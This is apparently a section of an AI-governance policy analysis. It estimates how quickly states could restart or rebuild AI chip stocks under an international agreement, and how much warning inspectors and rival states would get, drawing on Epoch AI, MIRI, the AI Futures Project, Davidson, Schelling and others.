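An agreement that destroyed only the chips in data centres could miss large stocks elsewhere. Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, seven times the target capacity. The stock of unfinished chips is larger. If 32,000 H100-equivalents leave the line every day and each spends 70 days between finished wafer and shipment, about 2.2 million are in progress at any time. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026, which Epoch AI uses, listed $8.8 billion of work in progress and $3.8 billion of raw materials across all its products. Epoch AI assumes that most of the raw materials bought for data-centre chips were memory. Unless the parties also destroyed or sealed these stocks, a rebuild could start with chips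 already within ten weeks of shipment.

### What other states could see

Outsiders have had trouble telling which chip a busy factory is making. TrendForce reported on 5 March 2026 that Nvidia had stopped making H200s. On 17 March, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that production was restarting, and Reuters reported that the restart had begun several weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the reported halt. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the outlook had changed within a couple of weeks. Reports also conflicted in July 2025, when one said that Nvidia did not plan to make more H20s and another soon afterwards said that it had ordered 300,000. A survey cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) found no rise in demand at Nvidia's suppliers.

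Inspectors inside the factories could do much better, and there are few factories to inspect. According to MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips came from one family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants could run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI would have inspectors monitor memory, logic, packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as the EUV machines. Inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

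Memory and packaging would be the most informative places to watch. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. If states banned new AI chips, memory and packaging lines would have few lawful customers, so the operator of any line that started up would have to explain why. AI chip production would be harder to notice at logic factories, which would still be making phone and computer chips. At an assumed 50 usable dies per wafer, 100,000 H100s would need 2,000 wafers, or 0.3% of the 640,000 that Epoch AI estimates the world's factories produced on the relevant processes in late 2025.

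A phone-chip factory could also switch back to AI chips fairly easily. IFP notes that TSMC's advanced processes share 85–90% of their tools. A ban that stopped AI chip production but spared those factories would leave the state with idle but intact capacity to make logic chips.

Packaging lines are a useful sign of rebuilding, but they are easier to hide than a new logic factory. Packaging doesn't need EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each, and Taiwanese toolmakers have more opportunity to supply packaging equipment than wafer equipment, which mostly comes from a few large international companies (TrendForce, 2025). Memory production has some chokepoints too. For example, SK Hynix buys nearly all of one kind of bonding machine from Hanmi, so Hanmi's order book would be worth inspecting.

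The warning time depends on which production step inspectors detect first. If they see a memory line start processing blank wafers, they have about eight months before the first finished chips. If the state already has memory and logic wafers and inspectors first detect packaging, they have about two months.

Continued production under supervision is harder to police than a ban, because inspectors have to find a small diversion from a large flow. If 95% of chips passed their final tests but the factories reported 93%, they could hide about 95,000 H100-equivalents among the supposed rejects every three months, at the output of late 2025. Inspectors would have to count the rejects as well as the good chips, and watch the rejects being destroyed. MIRI prefers supervised production because the chips have other uses, with a production ban as the alternative if monitoring proves infeasible. It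 would also control sales of chip-making equipment more strictly than sales of chips, since a factory can keep producing for many years after its owner leaves the agreement.

### States with their own factories and states that import

No country has the whole supply chain. The United States designs most AI chips and is home to Micron, a large memory maker, but it depends on Taiwan for most logic chip manufacturing and packaging. China has its own designers and factories, but they produce far less.

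IFP estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, China would need 146 days to make the target capacity and four years to make a million. Voronoi's higher figures show Huawei shipping 132,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, which would shorten these times to 70 days and just under two years.

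Huawei may not be able to sustain its rate of chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US export controls closed that market. If some of Huawei's chips use stored memory of this kind, its output could fall when the memory runs out. Inspectors would have to look for stored memory, because 7 million stacks would be enough for more than a million chips with six stacks each, as in the H200.

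An importer has to wait for government permission as well as for factories to make the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached China in August 2026, about eight months after Trump approved the sales, even though the chips had been in stock throughout. Washington wanted more safeguards, and Beijing was considering limits on purchases to help its own chipmakers. Most of each Chinese company's allowance also had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, Technopolis News, 2026).

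Sellers can also stop deliveries at short notice. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order.

An importer that wanted to rebuild openly would need permission from the countries most likely to object, and they could refuse. Its realistic alternatives are smuggling, which has moved large numbers of chips before, or a hidden reserve. A state with its own chip factories needs no such permission, so other states would have to rely on inspectors and satellite images of a few known plants to detect rebuilding.

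### Destroying a fraction, and counting errors

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simple agreement in which each side destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Greenblatt thinks this would probably be worse than a well-run comprehensive deal, because a deal that kept the chips could let the sides use them for safety research or ordinary business. But the simple agreement would be much easier to verify.

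Inspectors would still have to know how many chips each side had at the start. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate this number to within about 5%, because states probably won't try hard to hide their chips until fairly late and will therefore leave ordinary business records. That accuracy would be enough for a minimal version.

A reply to the proposal pointed out that counting errors matter more as the share destroyed rises. If a state destroys 90% of its chips but the other side has missed 5% of the original stock, the state keeps 15% instead of 10%, which is 50% more than intended. The figure is 14.5% if the 90% refers only to the counted chips, as in the table.

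| Share of counted chips destroyed | Intended remainder | Real remainder if 5% went uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% |

If 5% of a country's chips go uncounted, the error hardly matters when the agreement requires destroying 50% of them, but when it requires destroying 99%, the country keeps about six times what the agreement allows. China appears to have had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a country with that many, the uncounted 5% is 100,000 H100-equivalents, which equals the whole target capacity.

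Public counts are not close to being accurate to within 5%. According to the same reply, two estimates of Huawei's production in 2025, from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, differed by 50%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two. Governments could get better figures from the companies, but neither side would necessarily trust records the other supplied.

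Export controls have already given people a reason to hide chips, which also weakens Greenblatt's case for good records. Nanos and colleagues have consistently found more chips leaving the factories than data centres outside China report. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first sent them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But a count based on such records would need a lot of checking.

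Certified destruction also has to guard against substitution, since an owner might hand over broken chips or empty packages and keep the working chips. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and test a random sample before shredding. If 5% of the packages were dummies, a sample of 45 would have a 90% chance of containing at least one. Testing a sample would not detect chips that the owner never handed over.

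### Hidden chips

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how many chips could stay hidden. It assumes that China begins a competent diversion a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies well. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (the model's 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, rounds this to 98.5% of chips traced and 1.5% possibly hidden.

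The number of chips these percentages represent depends on when the deal starts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. With a stock of 15 million, the percentages come to between 15,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the target capacity. If the stock had grown to 100 million by the time of the deal, they would come to between 100,000 and 1.4 million, and even the low end would be enough to reach the target.

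Undeclared chips would give little warning, whether the parties stored or destroyed the declared ones. They are unsealed and already built, and their owner might have been running them from the first day. Other states would have to find the site from its power use or heat, or hear about it from somebody who worked there.

Hidden chips would matter more if the declared chips had been destroyed. Suppose one state has hidden 1% of the world's original stock. If the other 99% still exists, the hidden chips are a small addition. If states have destroyed 90% of the declared chips, the hidden ones make up about 9% of what is left. If they have destroyed 99%, the hidden chips make up about half, and if they have destroyed every declared chip, the cheating state has the only chips left.

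Defenders of the AI Futures plan argue against dismantling the chip industry because doing so would make a secret project more dangerous. They say a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while lawful projects were far larger. They then imagine a 2040 in which the industry is gone and talks on restarting AI development have dragged on for years. By then, the secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is close to automating AI research. The other states could not catch up quickly because they would have to rebuild their factories first, whereas states with sealed stockpiles could restart their own chips.

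The danger may be smaller than this. With few lawful data centres left, an unexplained load of 100 MW would be easier to notice. The secret project could replace failed chips only with spares it had hidden. It would also need a long time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state with 1.5% of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage under the plan. But that calculation assumes that other states keep their chips and continue developing AI. The plan's defenders don't think it is obvious how the contest would go if nobody else had chips.

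## Warning time and breakout time compared for stored and destroyed chips

Destroying chips delays a state for long only if the factories that make them have also stopped, so a fair comparison needs three cases in which the chips are destroyed, alongside the four storage arrangements. The target in every row is 100,000 H100-equivalents, and all figures are in days. The first number in each range is for a hurried owner with a practised crew and every advantage, and the second is for an owner working at an ordinary pace.

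| Arrangement | Restart time | Breakout time | Earliest indicator | Warning from the seal or production alarm alone | Warning if others also notice preparations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | 7–72 | 7–72 | Technicians called in | 3–68 | 3–68 |
| Stripped in place, parts to buy | 19–183 | 12–93 | Parts order | 8–89 | 8–123 |
| Warehoused, hall ready | 30–237 | 30–237 | Technicians called in | 26–233 | 26–233 |
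| Warehoused, no hall | 88–946 | 30–237 | Construction | 26–233 | 28–886 |
| Destroyed, factories running | 30–111 | 30–111 | Racks diverted from lawful buyers | 9–90 | 9–90 |
| Destroyed, factories idle | 131–406 | 131–406 | Production lines start up | 110–385 | 110–385 |
| Destroyed, factory tools gone | 863–1,319 | 315–406 | Orders for chip-making tools | 294–385 | 803–1,259 |

The restart times come from the earlier estimates and assume that parts are ordered after a deep halt. For the destroyed stock, the table adds the time to install about 550 racks of new chips (23–69 days) and to test and start them (4–21 days), assuming the owner has kept a hall for them.

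The delays in detection and assessment are assumptions. An electronic seal sends an alert within a day, and other states need three more days to be convinced. For a production alarm, detection and assessment take 21 days in total, because there are more innocent reasons to start a production line than to break a seal. Other states take 30 days to notice earlier preparations and 30 more to be convinced of their purpose. Where detecting preparations would give less warning than the alarm, the table uses the warning time from the alarm.

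If the response takes 45 days, as in the earlier examples, a hurried owner finishes 17 to 42 days before it under all four storage arrangements. Only destroying the chips, with factories idle or dismantled, leaves enough time to respond to a hurried owner. If the owner works at an ordinary pace, every arrangement in the table leaves enough time. The owner's readiness therefore matters at least as much as how the chips are stored, and it is harder for inspectors to observe.

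Destroying chips achieves little while the factories keep running. Breakout takes a hurried owner 30 days whether it collects its chips from a warehouse or from the end of a production line. Destruction shortens the warning from 26 days to 9, because seals give a faster and clearer alarm than factory records. This comparison applies only to a state that controls the factories, since an importer would first have to find a seller.

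At the other extreme, chips stored in a warehouse can provide almost as much warning as the strictest form of destruction if their owner has no data hall to run them in. At an ordinary building pace, the warning time can be as long as 886 days, which is within the range for a state that has lost its chip-making tools.

### One case day by day

The stock in a warehouse with no hall has the most stages, so it shows best how the numbers fit together.

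| Event | Day, hurried owner | Day, ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the hall begins | 0 | 0 |
| Other states notice the work | 30 | 30 |
| The work convinces them that a breakout is under way | 60 | 60 |
| The owner breaks the seals and sends the first chips | 58 | 709 |
| The seal alarm alone would convince other states | 62 | 713 |
| The hall is ready and crews start installing racks | 61 | 730 |
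| The last rack is in place | 84 | 925 |
| Target capacity is running | 88 | 946 |

If the owner hurries, the construction site gives 28 days of warning, only two more than the seals. A 45-day response that began on day 60 would end on day 105, 17 days late. The chips would be computing throughout those 17 days, and the owner would have completed one twelve-day training run of 10^26 FLOP and started another.

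At an ordinary pace, the construction site gives 886 days of warning and breaking the seals gives 233. But 60 days is an optimistic estimate of how long other states would take to be sure what a building was for. If they believed it was a lawful data centre until the seals broke, they would lose 653 days of warning but still have the other 233.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are days of warning if the owner hurries and other states notice every sign they can.

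| Arrangement | As above | Secret preparation | Leaders take 30 days longer | Target of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | 3 | 3 | None | 3 |
| Stripped in place | 8 | 8 | None | 8 |
| Warehoused, hall ready | 26 | 26 | None | 26 |
| Warehoused, no hall | 28 | 26 | None | About 730 |
| Destroyed, factories running | 9 | 9 | None | 17 |
| Destroyed, factories idle | 110 | 110 | 80 | 118 |
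| Destroyed, factory tools gone | 803 | 294 | 773 | 811 |

For stored chips, slow political judgement reduces warning time the most. An extra 30 days of hesitation eliminates the warning from every storage arrangement. No sensor can make up for this delay, because the seals in this example already report within a day.

Secret preparation barely shortens the warning for stored chips if the owner hurries, because there is hardly any time to notice preparations anyway. It shortens the warning more if the owner works at an ordinary pace. If the owner of a stripped stock bought its parts before the agreement, the longest warning falls from 123 days to 89. If the owner of a warehoused stock turns out to have a powered hall, the longest warning falls from 886 days to 233. For a destroyed stock whose factory tools are gone, secret preparation cuts the warning from 803 days to 294.

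The last column assumes ten times as many workers and parts. With a single crew fitting 24 racks a day, a million H100-equivalents from a warehouse would take 236 days instead of 30. With ten crews in ten halls, the time hardly changes, but more people know about the breach. If each worker has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does rises from about 5% with 50 people to 39% with 500. The 730 days for an owner with no hall is based on Abilene, which took about 26 months from the start of vertical construction to reach a million H100-equivalents. A state that built ten smaller sites at once might be faster.

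The worst case for other states is a complete stock in a powered hall with a trained crew on site. They would then have three days' warning with electronic seals and perhaps none with passive ones. Even this is better than leaving the same chips running under supervision, because an owner can switch running chips to prohibited training within hours.

### Measures that lengthen warning

The most effective measure is to keep the chips, the network parts and the halls apart. Moving a stock from its own hall to a warehouse, and making sure that no other hall is available, raises the shortest restart time from 7 days to 88 days. The parts have to be out of the owner's reach, for example in another country. An owner who wanted to cheat would then have to replace them or seize them, which would be an unmistakable breach.

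Separating the parts has drawbacks besides transport by lorry and damaged racks. The owner loses the use of its halls and has to trust whoever holds the parts. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, points out that if nuclear warheads are stored away from their missiles, as some have proposed, an enemy can disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the route between them. A stockpile with its parts in three places would have the same weakness. That might suit a rival that wanted to prevent a restart, but it would be a problem for an owner that counted on its chips to respond to someone else's breach.

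Destroying only the network parts is much cheaper than destroying the chips. Transceivers for 100,000 H100s cost about $140 million, around 5% of the price of the chips. But this adds little against a state that can requisition new transceivers from its own factories within a week, unless inspectors also watch those factories.

It also fails if the owner has spare transceivers elsewhere, so the parties would need to cap them. A lawful site with 1.5 million transceivers uses about 180,000 replacements a year. A cap of three months' supply would let it hold 45,000 spares, less than a third of the 145,000 that 40,000 newer chips need. The operator would have to hand in a failed unit for each new one, and a late delivery could leave some of its lawful chips idle.

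Notice rules cost almost nothing to run, but they constrain only states that choose to obey them. Finke finds that the recommended notice period of four months would be fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. A longer period may be appropriate for larger sites, since the fastest build of a gigawatt-scale data centre is planned to take 12 months. But a party facing a real threat from outside the agreement would also have to wait. The parties could allow a faster joint release in that case, provided no single state could trigger it.

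Destroying part of the stock lengthens warning only if too few chips remain to reach the target. With a target of 100,000 H100-equivalents, cutting a stock from 200,000 to 100,000 does not lengthen warning. Cutting it to 90,000 leaves the owner 10,000 short, but factories that are still running would make those in less than a day. If the factories are closed, the owner could have to wait months for the last 10,000, although it could start training on the other 90,000 in the meantime.

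### What other states could do with the time

Warning is of little use to a government with no response ready. Scher and colleagues envisage ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans, followed if necessary by action to disrupt the development of superintelligence. These responses take very different amounts of time. Sanctions take months to work, if they work at all, and in 2003 the Security Council did not express concern until 118 days after North Korea's first letter.

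With three days of warning, only measures prepared in advance could stop a restart. A utility outside the owner's control could cut the power, or the chips could be designed to stop working unless a rival state regularly supplied a code. Without such measures, the remaining options would be sabotage and a military strike. Short warning therefore favours automatic or violent responses, while a few months would give diplomats a chance to find out whether the alarm was false.

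The other states could also restart their own chips. This doesn't stop the breakout, but it limits how far the cheat gets ahead:

head start = detection delay + assessment delay + responder's restart time − cheat's breakout time

The cheat may have done much of its work before the breach, while the responder has to do all of its work after it is convinced that a breach has occurred. The figures below assume that both sides are owners in a hurry and have the same arrangement, that the cheat prepared in secret, and that the responder relies on the alarm.

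| Arrangement on both sides | Responder's restart time | Cheat's breakout time | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Stripped in place, parts to buy | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| Warehoused, hall ready | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Warehoused, no hall | 88 | 30 | 62 |
| Destroyed, factories idle | 131 | 131 | 21 |
| Destroyed, factory tools gone | 863 | 315 | 569 |

The slowest arrangements give the longest warning, but also the largest head start to a state that prepares in secret. A state that secretly rebuilt its chip-making tools would run its chips for 569 days before the other side caught up, unless it was stopped by other means. If both sides' chips are sealed in place, the head start is only four days, enough for a third of a 10^26 FLOP run. States should therefore prefer a fast form of storage if they plan to answer a breach by restarting their own chips, and a slow form if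 they plan to stop the breach. A neutral custodian could partly combine the advantages of both by holding both sides' parts and releasing them to the side that had kept the agreement.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's model, a country restarts after discovering a breach if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. In the illustrative figures, the gain is 1.2 and the cost and danger together come to 0.8, so the country restarts. The example puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do. If the chance with both were above about 53% and nothing else changed, the country would no longer restart. A government's threat to join a race is therefore less credible the more dangerous it believes AI to be.

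The model also gives a rough limit on how slow the response can be. In the example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond. The cheat initially needs 12 months to catch up, and Gan assumes that the other side can restart its chips instantly. If restarting took more than 5.1 months, the agreement would fail from the first day. Rebuilding a destroyed stock with idle factories takes between 4.3 and 13.3 months, though the cheat would also progress more slowly if its chips had been destroyed.

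### The dry-tinder debate

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that a stock of restricted computing power can make a failed deal worse than no deal. He is criticizing Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040* to hold back AI software while computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster.

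Two tenfold steps therefore make the explosion 25 times faster, and four make it about 600 times faster. According to Forethought's post, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033 and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Each side would know this, and might cheat for fear that the other was about to. Companies could also start using algorithms that had been published but banned. The speed-up would probably be smaller in practice, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available.

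One co-author of Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. That is nearly 7% a year, over three times the 2% chance of breakout in the earlier examples, though it also includes deals that degrade without breaking down.

A sealed surplus is a milder case, because it stays the same size as long as chip production stops. If the deal fails, the race resumes with roughly the hardware that existed when the parties sealed the surplus. That race would still be faster than if they had destroyed the surplus. By the same rule of thumb, a race with all the original chips would be five times faster than one with a tenth of them. The benefit of destruction is temporary if chip factories survive. At their late-2025 output, they could replace 90% of a world stock of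 15 million H100-equivalents in about nine months.

The AI Futures Project proposes making new computing capacity easy for the rival to destroy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, describes two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips could need a code from the other country to keep working. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each country's data centres would be within the other's reach. Staff would probably wreck the chips as they left, and neither side would have to bomb the other's cities.

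Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. A state that expects to lose its own data centres in return has a reason to let the cheating continue, whereas in nuclear deterrence the expectation of retaliation is what keeps a state from attacking. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might be most of the economy. China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the plan, the United States has less than twice China's computing capacity in 2040, but the United States would have ten times as much as China if both sides fell back on their cold-storage stashes.

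In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge, that dangerous activity might be ambiguous, and that a confident government might call the others' bluff. But Kokotajlo argues that states would accept those costs if they were frightened enough, and that the world would at least have gained several slower years. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is an unrestricted race, but less so if the alternative is a plan that never builds the extra chips.

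Davidson prefers a plan that would stop the construction of data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls it a reasonable alternative and concedes its main advantage: after a breakdown, the racers would first have to build the hardware. The objection is that governments can destroy a data centre but nobody can undo the invention of an algorithm. This is an argument for destroying surplus stored chips if the parties expect the deal to fail suddenly, and for keeping them if they expect to need the hardware for safety research.

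A faster race can be less dangerous if danger builds up with the time spent at each stage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while computing capacity grows and then passes through each later stage more quickly. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 units of accumulated danger during the wait but avoids 0.201 afterwards. The result could reverse if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Davidson worries about this kind of danger because people might have no time to notice a mistake.

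### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, attacking data centres. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* separates two claims in this argument. One is that states will sabotage each other anyway. The other is that governments should encourage this, by building the capacity for sabotage and announcing how they would escalate, because it would force everyone to develop AI on terms that others accept.

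If a sealed stockpile were being restarted, the proposal would let the owner's rivals respond faster than they could through diplomacy. They already know where the chips are, and they could attack the power, cooling or any of the thousands of working links that a restart needs.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such deterrence requires that others can monitor the forbidden activity, that the threatening state has the means and the will to act, and that the target responds to the threat as expected. It also warns that early warning could be very difficult if a dangerous capability needed only a little extra training on an existing model. It treats the breakout time for computing capacity as an open research question.

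The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related objection to Plan A. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other would see one. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A state that depended less on AI could use a doubtful warning as a pretext to destroy everyone's chips. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still be better than no agreement and invited proposals for better procedures.

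Storage answers part of this objection, because people can disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, but whether somebody has opened 500 sealed racks is a matter of fact. A broken seal is therefore a better trigger for deterrence than a judgement about what running chips are doing. However, sabotage within three days would require access planted in advance, and if the owner discovered that access, they would regard planting it as a hostile act in itself.

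### Schelling and the race to rearm

Schelling doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safer, because states would keep the knowledge, people and equipment to rebuild them. He thought the useful question was how many weapons a government could assemble and how soon. Restart time similarly describes how soon a government could have a given number of chips running again.

Schelling expected a dozen or so disarmed countries to have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and to have picked out each other's facilities as targets. In a crisis, each would hurry to rearm, assuming the others were doing the same. The first to succeed could attack its rivals' rebuilding efforts or demand their surrender. By this argument, sealed stockpiles could make every political crisis a potential AI crisis, with crews practising restarts and rivals practising attacks on storage sites.

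Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, gives the best reply to Schelling. A few nuclear weapons can destroy cities but are poor at defeating armies, so being first to rearm is worth less than Schelling assumed. States that had agreed to disarm would also have set up a swift conventional military response to cheating, and would weigh the costs before rearming. Bollfrass adds that they could hardly have agreed to disarm without much better relations.

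This reply only partly applies to chips. A chip agreement could come much earlier in a rivalry, and the MIRI draft assumes little trust between its parties. The value of being first is also less certain. A four-day lead with 100,000 chips would probably not be decisive if both sides were far from superintelligence, but it could matter a great deal if they were weeks away. Schelling's fear is therefore more serious the closer AI development is to an intelligence explosion when an agreement stops it.

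### When a warning makes the other side restart first

The greatest danger from an ambiguous warning may be the reaction to it. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), describes how mobilisation in 1914, which relied on railways and army reserves, was difficult and dangerous to stop once it had begun, and how preparing for war involved the same steps as starting one.

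Stored chips could create the same trap, in which each side's defensive steps give the other more reason to be afraid. Suppose one state sends technicians to repair the pumps in a sealed hall. Its rival sees them arrive, fears a restart and calls in its own crew as a precaution. To the first state, the rival then appears to be preparing a breakout.

As noted earlier, a suspicious pattern of orders appeared in 10% of ordinary years. If two states watch each other for ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm of this kind is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If either state restarted its chips in response, the agreement would probably not last the decade. For seal alarms, with a false-alarm rate of 1% a year, the chance over the same period is 18%, which is still too high for an automatic restart.

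The pressure on a government to restart its chips first depends on what it loses by waiting. If both stockpiles take seven days to restart and the seals work, a state that waits for proof that its rival has restarted ends up four days behind. If its own chips are in a warehouse with a data hall ready, while its rival's are sealed in place, it ends up 27 days behind, enough time for the rival to complete two 10^26 FLOP training runs. Storing both sides' chips the same way therefore reduces the pressure to restart first, as does fast monitoring.

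The parties could also match the response to the strength of the evidence. They would respond to an unusual order with an inspection, and to a refused inspection with preparations that everyone could see. They would restart chips only after confirming a mass opening of racks. Scheduling maintenance with the other side's inspectors present would remove the most common innocent cause of alarm. For nuclear weapons, Schelling suggests a crash "rearmament agreement" as a last resort, under which all sides build small arsenals subject to existing inspections. For chips, each side could restart the same small number under inspection while they tried to save the rest of the agreement.
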